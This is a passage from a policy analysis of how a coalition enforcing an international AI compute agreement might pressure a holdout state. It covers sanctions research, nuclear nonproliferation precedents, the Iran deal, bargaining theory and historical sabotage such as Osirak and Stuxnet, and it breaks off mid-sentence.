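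Sanctions that sought something modest, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded about half the time. Attempts to change a government, weaken an adversary's armed forces or win some other major policy change each succeeded about 30 percent of the time. In their 1990 edition, the researchers classed nuclear non-proliferation as a modest goal. But a government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant would hardly see giving it up as a modest concession, so 30 percent is probably the better guide for the coalition.

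Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes that the 1990 edition had found among 115 cases and accepted only five. Pape counts sanctions as a success if the target concedes a significant part of the demand, does so after sanctions are threatened or imposed, and has no more convincing reason to concede. Of the other 35 cases, he found no real concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes, and judged the evidence on three inconclusive. He judged that force or a foreign-backed coup had settled the remaining 18. Rhodesia's white minority government, for example, held out against sanctions from 1965 and gave up power in 1979, when it was losing ground in a guerrilla war.

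Some of Pape's verdicts are open to dispute too. He attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, while many historians give more weight to American pressure on the pound. He also rechecked only the cases counted as successes, so his recount could only lower the success rate. Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, challenged the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

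They disagree largely because Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions had helped, while Pape asked whether they had worked without force. The higher figure from Hufbauer and colleagues is somewhat encouraging for a coalition that keeps force in reserve. Pape's figure is more relevant if the coalition hopes that sanctions will spare it from having to bomb a data centre.

Neither count includes many disputes that ended before anyone imposed sanctions. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. Nearly half of the cases are trade disputes, which Pape left out because a government in a trade dispute mainly weighs one sum of money against another. The paper's success rate doubles if negotiated settlements count as successes and cases with unresolved or unknown outcomes are left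 out.

| Study | Sample | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 observations, 1914–2000 | Goal at least partly met, with at least a modest contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | Significant concession that force or another cause does not explain better | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict definition | 1,412 cases, 1945–2005 | Target gives in, wholly or partly | 27% of all cases, 38% of those with a known outcome |
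| Morgan and colleagues, loose definition | The same | Negotiated settlements count too | 41% of all cases, 56% of those with a known outcome |

The Global Sanctions Data Base is larger still, and its fourth release covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, 2025). Its compilers judge success largely from official statements, and governments have a reason to describe their own sanctions as effective. One of the compilers, Yoto Yotov, told The New York Times in 2022 that sanctions are very painful economically but do not necessarily achieve their ultimate goals. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) reports an academic consensus that sanctions lead to some meaningful change in behaviour in about 40 percent of cases.

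### Threats, and the states that ignore them

Nuclear weapons programmes are a closer parallel to a compute holdout than most of these cases. In the 1970s the US Congress began passing laws that required penalties for states seeking the bomb. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, compared countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000. He found that the threat of sanctions, once credible, deterred states that depended on the United States for trade or protection from starting a programme. Sanctions did not halt programmes already under way. Nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so over the next three decades, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

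Miller explains the poor record of imposed sanctions as a selection effect. Suppose 100 states are tempted to build a prohibited AI system, and the coalition threatens sanctions. Seventy drop the idea. The coalition sanctions the other 30, and six of those give in. Imposed sanctions have worked in only 20 percent of cases, although 76 of the 100 states have given up the system. A more effective threat can make the record look worse. If 85 states yielded to the threat and only one of the remaining 15 gave in after being sanctioned, imposed sanctions would have worked in about 7 percent of cases, but 86 states would have given up the system.

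Suppose 100 states consider leaving the agreement and building. Under the threat of sanctions, 70 hold back, and sanctions then stop 6 of the 30 that go ahead, for an overall success rate of 76 percent. A holdout that has left the agreement and announced its project is one of the 30, because it knew about the threat and went ahead anyway, so the coalition should expect odds nearer to 20 percent than to 76. The 76 percent figure may also overstate the policy's effect, because some of the 70 might have held back without any threat. If 40 of them would have, the threat and the sanctions together stopped 36 states.

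The cases that Morgan and colleagues collected show a milder version of this pattern. By their loose definition of success, 262 of the 567 cases that never went beyond a threat succeeded (46 percent), compared with 314 of the 845 cases in which governments imposed sanctions (37 percent).

Miller later expanded the argument into a book. Its reviewers in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) largely accepted that American sanctions had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Julia Macdonald pointed out that the main exporters of nuclear technology tightened their own rules in the same years, which makes it hard to say how much the sanctions achieved. Andrew Coe thought Miller had neglected the Soviet Union's cooperation with Washington to stop proliferation. A compute coalition led by the United States and China would combine threats of sanctions, supplier controls and cooperation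 between rivals, so it could hope for a similar result without knowing which of them mattered most.

Pressure has occasionally stopped a nuclear programme already under way. South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant in 1976 after the United States and Canada threatened its nuclear supplies and financing. Pape accepts this as one of five successes, and South Korea lost no measurable output. Miller argues in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* that a threat can stop a programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Jacob (2023) studied Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran and found that sanctions had sometimes helped to end a nuclear programme by limiting its resources or changing the government's motives.

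Taiwan shows how slowly sanctions can work. Hufbauer and colleagues, in their 1990 edition, counted American pressure on Taiwan in 1976 as a success. Pape counted it as a failure, because Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel but carried on. Taiwan ended its weapons programme only in 1988, under renewed American pressure.

Pakistan had more reason to doubt American resolve. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme, but resumed it two years later because it wanted help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Pakistan tested a nuclear bomb in 1998.

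The first state to defy a compute agreement might well misjudge the threat of sanctions, since no coalition would yet have imposed them for breaking such an agreement. This is a reason to write the sanctions into the agreement, where a government will see them before it decides to leave. If the first state to leave did so because it doubted the threat, it might reconsider once the coalition imposes the sanctions.

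### What goes with success

Hufbauer and colleagues' cases allow some simple comparisons. The rates for outside help come from combining their counts for each type of goal.

| Circumstance | Share at least partly successful |
|---|---|
| Earlier relations cordial, neutral or antagonistic | 46%, 33%, 19% |
| Target democratic, mixed or autocratic | 47%, 34%, 28% |
| Target without or with help from an outside power | 38%, 21% |
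| Sanctions on finance and all trade, on finance alone, or on trade alone | 40%, 36%, 25% |

These circumstances overlap, and several lose statistical significance when the researchers control for the others. The link between success and the cost to the target is less affected by these controls. Successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its national output, and failed ones 1.6 percent. Dependence on trade with the sanctioning states matters mainly when the demand is large. Among attempts to weaken a military power or win a major change of policy, targets that gave in had done more than a third of their trade with the sanctioning states, compared with less than a quarter for those that did not.

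Successful sanctions were also shorter, lasting an average of 4.4 years compared with 8.4 for failures, though this is partly because governments rarely admit defeat by lifting sanctions that are not working. Hufbauer and colleagues advise imposing heavy sanctions at once, since gradual ones give the target time to find other suppliers and rally its people. This is hard for a large group of states, which needs time to agree. The members of a compute agreement could avoid some of this delay by agreeing on a package of sanctions before any state leaves.

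The studies disagree about whether sanctions work better when more states impose them. Morgan and colleagues found that multilateral sanctions succeeded 51 percent of the time and unilateral ones 31 percent. Hufbauer and colleagues found no difference on average, because a large group may agree only on weak measures, but the successful sanctions in their data that had the most ambitious goals involved more cooperation. Giving up superintelligence is an ambitious demand, so the coalition would probably benefit from having more members.

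The states outside the sanctioning group may matter more than the group's size. A rival power can replace the target's lost trade and reassure its leaders. Sanctions cases in which the target had such help lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with less than six for the rest. Governments try to prevent this help with secondary sanctions, which penalise third parties that trade with the target. In 2007 Hufbauer and colleagues thought such pressure on allies seldom worked. European governments had passed laws forbidding their companies to comply with the sanctions, and Washington had waived penalties on European firms that invested in Iranian oil and gas.

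The sanctions on Iran after 2010 suggest that sceptics of sanctions are too pessimistic. The United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from the dollar if they handled certain Iranian business, and Iran's oil exports fell by more than half between 2011 and 2013. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an interim deal in November 2013, a few months after electing a president who had promised to ease the country's isolation. A coalition that included both the United States and China would have even more power over third parties, since few banks could give up the dollar and few countries could stop trading with China.

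Autocratic governments are harder to coerce with sanctions. Pape argues that even unpopular rulers can often protect themselves and their supporters by shifting the losses onto opponents and people without political power. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions against autocracies succeeded only 9 percent of the time when they demanded major policy changes that did not concern military power or the government itself, though this figure comes from a small number of cases.

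Sanctions would have mixed prospects against an oil-exporting monarchy that seized American-owned data centres. It might have friendly relations with Washington and depend heavily on foreign trade, both of which would help sanctions succeed. But its rulers would not face an election, and other countries would want its oil. Hufbauer and colleagues note that sanctions by one country have had little effect on oil exporters because the exporters can sell elsewhere. China's membership in the agreement would close off much of that market if China was willing to pay more for oil from other suppliers.

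Sanctions also work only if the target believes that giving in will end them. CNAS (2019) argues that the United States has damaged its own credibility by punishing states that had limited their nuclear programmes. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 in return for better relations, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. A holdout's leaders would know about both cases, but the coalition could make its offer more believable by stating in advance what the holdout must shut down, who will verify it and which sanctions will then end.

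### Russia since 2022

Russia is the largest economy to face sweeping sanctions in recent decades. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut several large banks off from SWIFT, the main messaging system for international payments. Later that year the European Union banned most imports of Russian oil by sea, and the G7 countries tried to cap the price other buyers paid.

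The rouble lost almost half its value within two weeks of the 2022 sanctions on Russia, and the central bank doubled its main interest rate to 20 percent. The International Monetary Fund predicted in April that the economy would shrink by 8.5 percent that year. It shrank by less than 2 percent, then grew by around 4 percent in both 2023 and 2024. Much of that growth came from weapons production and soldiers' pay, so it overstates how well most Russians were living. By late 2024 inflation was above 8 percent, and the central bank had raised its rate to 21 percent. Sanctions and the cost of the war both contributed to the strain.

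Trade with other countries made up for much of what Russia lost. India bought little Russian oil before the war but soon became one of its largest buyers. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that it became cheaper for Russia to trade with China, India and Turkey, even after accounting for wider changes in world trade. They think this may offset the effect of Western sanctions and could even leave Russia better off. Their estimate covers only trade, and a country can trade as much as before while paying more for worse goods.

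Sanctions may have made Russia's war in Ukraine more expensive, but three years after the invasion they had not persuaded its government to stop. A compute coalition that included China would have one advantage, because China did the most to replace the trade Russia lost to sanctions. The coalition would be in a far worse position if China were the holdout. China produces about 17 percent of the world's output, compared with Russia's 2 percent, and many members would be cutting off their own largest supplier. This would be harder than giving up Russian gas, which Europe found difficult. If the United States left, the coalition would also lose control over access to the dollar, its strongest means of putting pressure on banks.

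### Years of pressure against months of training

Even successful sanctions are usually slow. In Hufbauer and colleagues' study, successful sanctions took 4.4 years on average, and the fastest group, those imposed over minor military adventures, took 1.3 years. The cases that Morgan and colleagues collected ended sooner, about half of them within a year, but many of those were trade disputes or threats that nobody carried out. Iran signed the 2015 nuclear deal more than eight years after the first UN sanctions on it. During that time, it increased its centrifuges from a few hundred to about 19,000.

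A state outside the agreement with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If that is enough to produce a dangerous system, sanctions would have to work about 55 times as fast as successful sanctions do on average. It would still be worth threatening them beforehand, but they could hardly stop the run once it had started.

Sanctions are more likely to work in time if a dangerous system needs 10^28 FLOP. With no better methods and no chip failures, the same chips would take eight years. If the holdout lost a tenth of its chips each year but made its methods 1.5 times as efficient annually, and delayed the run to benefit from those gains, it could do the equivalent in nearly seven years. Sanctions that took the average time to succeed would still work before then. If efficiency tripled every year, the holdout would need only about three years, and such sanctions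 would work too late. A poor state trying to reach 10^26 FLOP with 1,000 smuggled chips would face the same timetable. The coalition would therefore have to impose sanctions on the first day, before it knew how quickly the holdout's researchers were improving their methods.

Sanctions would also do little to cut the project's funding. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts of electricity, which would cost around $70 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. In a country with an annual output of $500 billion, the average loss from successful sanctions, 3.3 percent of output, would be $16.5 billion. After a loss that size, the government could still easily pay to run the chips it already had. In Jacob's terms, the sanctions would have to change the government's motives, because they could not limit the project's resources enough. They might change its motives if it mainly wanted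 commercial success. A government that believed superintelligence would soon make it safe from every enemy could decide that a few years of recession were worth it.

### The cost to civilians

Sanctions mostly hurt people who have no say in the project. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2025) compares death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. It estimates that sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the UN caused about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95 percent interval 368,000 to 761,000), more than five times the number of people killed in battle each year over the same period. Children under five accounted for about half of all the deaths it attributes to sanctions since the 1970s.

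Sanctions could kill in several ways. A government that loses revenue may spend less on clinics, and a country that earns less foreign currency can import less food and medicine. Aid organisations may also struggle to work there. The effect on infant deaths grew with time, from a rise of about 6 percent during the first three years of economic sanctions to more than 10 percent after seven years.

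transnational.live's *What Mearsheimer Gets Right — and Wrong — About 38 Million Sanctions Deaths* (2026) points out that this much-quoted total for the past half-century is a statistical estimate, not a count of individual deaths. It is hard to separate the harm done by sanctions from the harm done by whatever provoked them, because governments often impose sanctions on countries already suffering from war, repression or economic collapse, which also kill people.

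To try to deal with this, Rodríguez and colleagues compared sanctioned countries with similar countries that were not sanctioned, and checked that death rates were not already rising before the sanctions started. They also used countries' voting records at the UN to predict which ones the United States and Europe would sanction for political reasons. This works only if the disagreements behind those votes do not affect health in some other way, which is hard to be sure of. In that test, sanctions imposed without the UN had a clear effect only on newborns and infants, so the estimates for older people are less secure.

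The study also found no significant effect from UN sanctions, which is surprising because the UN embargo on Iraq in the 1990s was among the harshest ever. But Iraq also shows that mortality figures can be unreliable. A 1999 survey led many people to believe that the embargo had contributed to the deaths of half a million children. Later surveys found no such rise in child mortality, and researchers concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the data.

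If the estimate is roughly right, sanctions add deaths equal to about 0.02 percent of the population each year. In a country of 50 million people, that would be about 10,000 deaths a year, or 44,000 over the 4.4 years that successful sanctions take on average. A rich country with good hospitals would probably lose fewer people, and a poor one more. Someone who thinks the holdout's project could kill everyone will accept those deaths if the sanctions have a real chance of working, but the case for sanctions is much weaker if the model will be finished in a month.

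The coalition could reduce the harm to civilians by exempting food, medicine and the payments for them. Exemptions are not always enough, because banks and shipping companies often refuse lawful business with a sanctioned country for fear of breaking the rules by mistake. The coalition would need to name banks that could handle these payments and promise not to penalise them for doing so. It could also freeze the assets of the officials and companies behind the project before it restricted the whole economy, though that would put less pressure on the government and delay the wider restrictions.

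## Negotiating with the holdout

A government that stops building under sanctions still has its original reason for wanting advanced AI. It may fear an attack, want the prestige of a leading AI power, hope to make money, or distrust the United States and China, which would run the agreement. The coalition could tailor an offer to each motive, but the state would have some reason to doubt each offer.

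| Why the state is building | What the coalition could offer | Why the state might doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of attack | A defence treaty or a promise not to attack | The guarantors could break their word once it had disarmed |
| Prestige | A seat on the Executive Council | The two founders could settle everything important in private |
| Economic gain | Supervised computing power, AI services or a share of profits | The suppliers could cut it off |
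| Distrust of the leaders | A role in inspecting American and Chinese data centres | The leaders could still hide a project |
| Relief from sanctions | Lifting them in stages | A later government could restore them |

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) compares several security treaties and finds that they often give states clear benefits for joining or staying. MIRI suggests opening the coalition's computing clusters to members for socially useful work, and having richer members help cover poorer members' costs. A former holdout could send its work to a monitored data centre abroad, where inspectors would check that the work was limited to running existing models or approved small training jobs.

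In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits. Access is probably the safest for the coalition, which could withdraw it at any time. For the same reason, it is worth less to a state that wants to be independent. Giving the state chips would avoid this problem but shorten its breakout time.

Scher and colleagues expect the Executive Council to admit other states with significant leverage over AI. But the council works by consensus, so a former holdout given a full seat could veto sanctions against itself. A seat without a veto would be safer, though it would carry less prestige.

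Scholefield and colleagues think trade and benefit sharing are more promising than joint research, and cite a finding that treaties on trade or finance have worked better than others. That is encouraging if the holdout mainly wants money, but a government that fears invasion will want protection, and promises of protection have a poor record.

### What Iran agreed to in 2015

The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep enriching uranium, but within limits meant to keep it about a year away from having enough for a bomb. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for power reactors usually contains under 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent. The early stages of enrichment take most of the work, so uranium at 20 percent has already had about 90 percent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Congressional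 Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal limited the number of centrifuges Iran could have, the level to which it could enrich uranium and the amount of enriched uranium it could keep (*Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2015; Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions*, 2015).

| | Before | Under the deal | Duration |
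|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | Up to 20%, until an interim deal in 2014 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Extra monitoring | Limited access beyond declared nuclear sites | Centrifuge parts and uranium ore concentrate | 20 and 25 years |
| Time to produce material for one bomb | 2 to 3 months | About a year | At least 10 years |

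The stockpile cap removed most of Iran's head start. The 300-kilogram limit included the fluorine in uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process, so Iran could keep only about 200 kilograms of uranium. Enriched to 3.67 percent, that uranium contained about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kilograms that inspectors treat as enough for one bomb. Iran would have had to make most of its bomb material from natural uranium, with about a quarter of its former centrifuges.

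The two sides exchanged concessions in stages. Under the interim deal, Iran froze most of its programme in January 2014 and received $700 million a month of its own oil revenue. The United States, the EU and the UN lifted most of their nuclear sanctions only on 16 January 2016, the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the required cuts.

### What the American exit did to later offers

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Iran nuclear deal and restore its sanctions. His officials argued that sanctions relief had paid for Iran's "malign activities" in the region and that the deal did not restrict its missiles. But both the Obama and Trump administrations had certified that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. The other parties tried to save the deal, but many of their companies left Iran because they feared American penalties.

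Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. By December 2020 it needed only three to four months to produce enough material for a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). The deal had let Iran store its surplus centrifuges under seal instead of destroying them, which made it easier to expand again. But storage also made the deal easier for Iran to accept, since it could rebuild its capacity if the other side broke its word.

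Iran had foreseen that a new American president might leave the deal. Common Dreams (2015) reported during the talks that Iran wanted the UN Security Council to endorse the deal before the next president took office in 2017. The Council did so in July 2015, but its resolution could not keep the United States in. When the two governments negotiated indirectly over a return to the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again. President Biden's officials replied that they could not bind his successors. The talks failed partly over this guarantee and partly over other issues, including the IAEA's questions about undeclared nuclear material. Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, two days before the next planned round of talks with Washington, is unlikely to have increased Iran's trust.

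A formal treaty might have helped, since the 2015 deal was a political commitment that the US Senate never ratified. But presidents have left ratified treaties too. George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, despite Russian objections.

### Libya and Ukraine

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced in December 2003 that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Libya handed over centrifuge parts and a bomb design. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. When Libyans rebelled in 2011, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's army, and rebels killed him that October.

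Gaddafi's programme was far from producing a bomb, so keeping it might not have saved him. The governments that intervened said they were protecting civilians, and they had never promised to defend him against his own people. But North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to attack. When John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, held up Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, a senior North Korean official angrily rejected the comparison.

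When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, although Moscow still controlled the launch codes. In December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised in writing to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine also received fuel for its power stations and American aid, and it sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

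The 1994 Budapest Memorandum gave Ukraine "assurances", a deliberately weaker word than "guarantees". It required the other signatories to seek help for Ukraine only if someone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons, and only from the Security Council, where Russia could veto any response. Britain and the United States later sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money, but they had never promised to fight for it.

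A compute holdout would want a stronger security guarantee, perhaps a defence treaty with foreign troops stationed on its soil. The coalition could probably agree not to attack a state that kept to its limits. It would be much more reluctant to protect the state's rulers from a revolt, though that may be the protection an autocrat wants most.

### Why a good bargain can fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why governments fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over, since some division of it should leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that a government cannot always credibly promise to keep to a division after the balance of power changes. This problem can arise even when neither side is lying or misinformed, because both can see that the side that gains power will have a reason to demand more and that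 no higher authority can stop it.

Suppose a coalition and a holdout with 100,000 chips are disputing something worth 100 to each of them. If they fought, each would have an even chance of winning all of it and would suffer damage worth 10. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to each, and both would prefer any split that gave the holdout between 40 and 60 to fighting.

The coalition offers the holdout a share of 50 if it first gives up its chips. Without them, the holdout's chance of winning a fight would fall to 20 percent, and fighting would be worth only 10 to it. The coalition could then cut the holdout's share to just over 10, and the holdout would still not fight. The holdout can foresee this, so it refuses the offer, even though an even split would be better for both sides than a conflict.

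Paying in advance might solve the problem. Before giving up the chips, the holdout would need at least 30 to cover its drop from 40 to 10. The coalition could afford up to 50, because it would end up with about 90 before subtracting the payment, and fighting is worth only 40 to it. But the payment would have to be something the coalition could not take back, such as cash. In Fearon's fuller model, the shift in power can also be so large that no single payment makes up for it.

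Fearon illustrates a similar problem with Finland in 1939. Stalin demanded some small islands that he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Chips resemble those islands because the two sides are negotiating over them, and whoever holds them will be stronger in the next negotiation.

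The coalition has the same problem in reverse if the holdout keeps its chips. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that a state that built one might become too powerful to punish, so no promise it made beforehand would be reliable. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems too. Even if a superintelligence cannot be divided, because a state either has one or does not, the two sides could share the benefits if each trusted the other to hand over its part.

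### Making the promises more believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. A holdout would want similar reassurance from the coalition's leaders. Public promises help a little, because breaking them damages a government's reputation, but a dominant state might no longer care about its reputation. Spending money now to show good faith is even less convincing, because an aggressive government would do the same: it has the most to gain from avoiding an attack until it is dominant.

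They find more promise in escrow, in which a government deposits assets that it gets back only if it keeps its word. Even a large deposit might be worth less than the gains from cheating, and governments have little experience of using escrow this way. But the holdout would only have to think that accepting the deal was less dangerous than continuing to build.

Dividing the bargain into small steps would also help. Fearon notes that the commitment problem leads to war only when even the smallest possible transfer would sharply change a state's chances of winning. Chips can be handed over in batches. A state with 100,000 H100s that surrendered 10,000 would need 32 days instead of 29 for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so it would not lose much if the coalition then failed to pay. But ten monthly batches would take ten months, and the state could finish the run in about one, so it would have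 to stop training and readmit inspectors before the exchange began.

### A capped programme outside the agreement

A holdout that refused to join might still accept a limit like Iran's. For a state with 100,000 H100s, a settlement could work as follows:

1. The state stops all large training runs within days and readmits inspectors. In return, the coalition releases some of its frozen assets each month.
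2. The state keeps about 8,000 H100s at one inspected site and sells the rest to members in batches. At 2025 prices for new chips, 92,000 H100s would cost the coalition just under $3 billion.
3. After each batch, the coalition lifts a named set of sanctions and provides computing time at monitored data centres in several other countries.
4. Both sides leave deposits with a neutral state. The holdout loses its deposit if it expels the inspectors, and the coalition loses its own if it restores sanctions without an agreed finding of a breach.

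With 8,000 H100s, the state would need about a year to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, the same warning time that the Iran deal aimed for. Aarne and Petrie argue that an AI agreement is more stable when the first state to defect gains less, and a state with 8,000 chips would gain much less by breaking out than one with 100,000.

The cap would be harder to maintain than Iran's. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, the coalition would have to cut the cap from 8,000 H100s to about 2,700 after one year and 900 after two to preserve the same warning time. It could instead restrict research, as the Iran deal did by limiting work on better centrifuges, but inspectors would find new algorithms much harder to detect than new machines. The original 8,000 chips could already exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in under four days, so the settlement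 makes sense only if members think the real danger starts well above that ceiling.

### Whether a settlement would reward defiance

Members that had obeyed the rules would see a state break them and receive money and computing time. American critics of the 1994 deal with North Korea complained that it, too, rewarded a state for breaking the rules. The Iran deal says its terms should not set a precedent for any other state, but other states could still treat them as one. In March 2015, before the deal was finished, the former Saudi intelligence chief Turki al-Faisal said his country would want whatever Iran got.

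The coalition could make the settlement clearly worse than membership. Members would keep their larger data centres, trade chips normally and have a say in the rules, while the capped state would lose more than nine-tenths of its chips. A government thinking of copying the holdout would also have to expect sanctions before any settlement. That prospect is a weaker deterrent than it was in Iran's case, because Iran spent nearly a decade under UN sanctions before they were lifted, while an AI holdout could be in a position to bargain within a month.

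A holdout might also take the money and then threaten to resume training unless it got more. The coalition could reduce that risk by paying mostly in services it can cut off, such as computing time. But for the reasons Fearon gives, the holdout will want payment that the coalition cannot take back. Deposits with a neutral state are a compromise, provided both sides trust that state. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) concludes that agreements to share AI's benefits would need very robust technical and institutional measures to inspire real confidence.

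Setting a bad precedent matters less if few states could follow it. Only a limited number have 100,000 H100-equivalents to bargain with, and the coalition could refuse to negotiate with states that had far fewer. If the alternative is a 10^26 FLOP run next month, a year's warning probably justifies a deal, as long as the coalition uses the year to reduce the holdout's stock of chips further.

### What a Chinese government would weigh

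A settlement of this size would not suit China, which has far more chips and would expect to help write the rules. Finke thinks governments' willingness to sign may depend heavily on the gap between the two leading countries, which he puts at about seven months. A halt would keep the United States from increasing its lead, but Chinese leaders might see it as making second place permanent. The MIRI draft partly addresses this concern by setting its ceiling below what both countries have already done, although American companies could keep using their better existing models.

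Access to foreign chips and memory is a valuable offer to China while it cannot make equivalents. The offer will lose value as Chinese factories improve, so China might have less reason to stay in the agreement after ten years than it had to join. China also has reason to doubt any American promise to sell, because the United States has changed its chip rules so often.

Prestige could make the agreement more attractive to China. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai, and the MIRI draft would make China one of two founding powers. The Communist Party also has reason to fear an AI that nobody can control.

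Local politics would make compliance harder. Provincial officials compete for data centres and AI companies, which bring investment and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution after 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Beijing might do the same for AI. It already lets the IAEA inspect some civilian nuclear plants, but allowing foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be a larger concession, because the same buildings may hold commercial and military secrets.

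## Using sabotage and military force

If a holdout refuses every offer, the coalition could try to wreck its project. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Some of these attacks delayed the target's program by years and others by only months. Several also led the target to work harder on its program and hide more of it.

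### Osirak, Syria and Stuxnet

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started running. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, and supporters of such strikes often cite the raid as a success. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls that view misleading at best and points to the scholars Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Dan Reiter and Richard Betts, who disagree with it.

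Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, used Iraqi sources to reconstruct the programme's history. She found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, without a firm plan. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein's government began a secret and much more determined effort to enrich uranium. Enrichment was slower and harder than the plutonium route, so the raid did delay Iraq. But by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and the programme ended only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Nobody knows whether Iraq would have got that far sooner with Osirak intact, but inspectors would have been visiting the reactor, whereas they missed most of the secret programme.

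In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that, according to the CIA, held a nearly finished reactor of North Korean design. Syria denied this, cleared the ruins and let inspectors visit only once. It did not retaliate, perhaps because Israel said nothing about the raid for ten years, sparing President Assad a public humiliation. There is no public evidence that Syria built another reactor. But it had depended on North Korean help, and a civil war began in 2011, so the effect of the raid alone is hard to judge. The closest match among AI holdouts would be a poor state with one smuggled cluster and few engineers.

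Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. Most experts think the United States and Israel made it, though neither has admitted it. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the beginning of 2010. American officials reportedly believed the sabotage had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, but other analysts saw little lasting effect, because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising. Researchers discovered the worm in 2010 after it had spread to computers outside the plant. A similar American attempt against North Korea reportedly failed because the country's nuclear computers were too isolated.

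*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites both operations as precedents for sabotaging AI projects. The North Korean case is the more relevant precedent because a holdout that has announced its plans will expect sabotage.

*Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, compares past attacks on nuclear facilities and finds a mixed record of slowing the targets down. The record is mixed partly because of wartime cases. Norwegian saboteurs damaged the plant that supplied Germany with heavy water in February 1943, but Germany repaired it within months, and the Allies had to attack twice more to cut off the supply. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr several times in the 1980s, and Iran did not connect it to the grid until 2011. In 1991 the United States bombed the Iraqi nuclear sites it knew about, but inspectors later found and destroyed much more. The attackers in these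 cases could return repeatedly, or had troops or inspectors to destroy what the attacks had missed. A coalition planning a single strike on a data centre would have neither advantage.

### Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites. It also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States joined in, dropping bombs designed to reach the underground enrichment halls at Fordow and Natanz and firing missiles at a third site, Isfahan. The fighting stopped two days later. Estimates of the damage differed widely:

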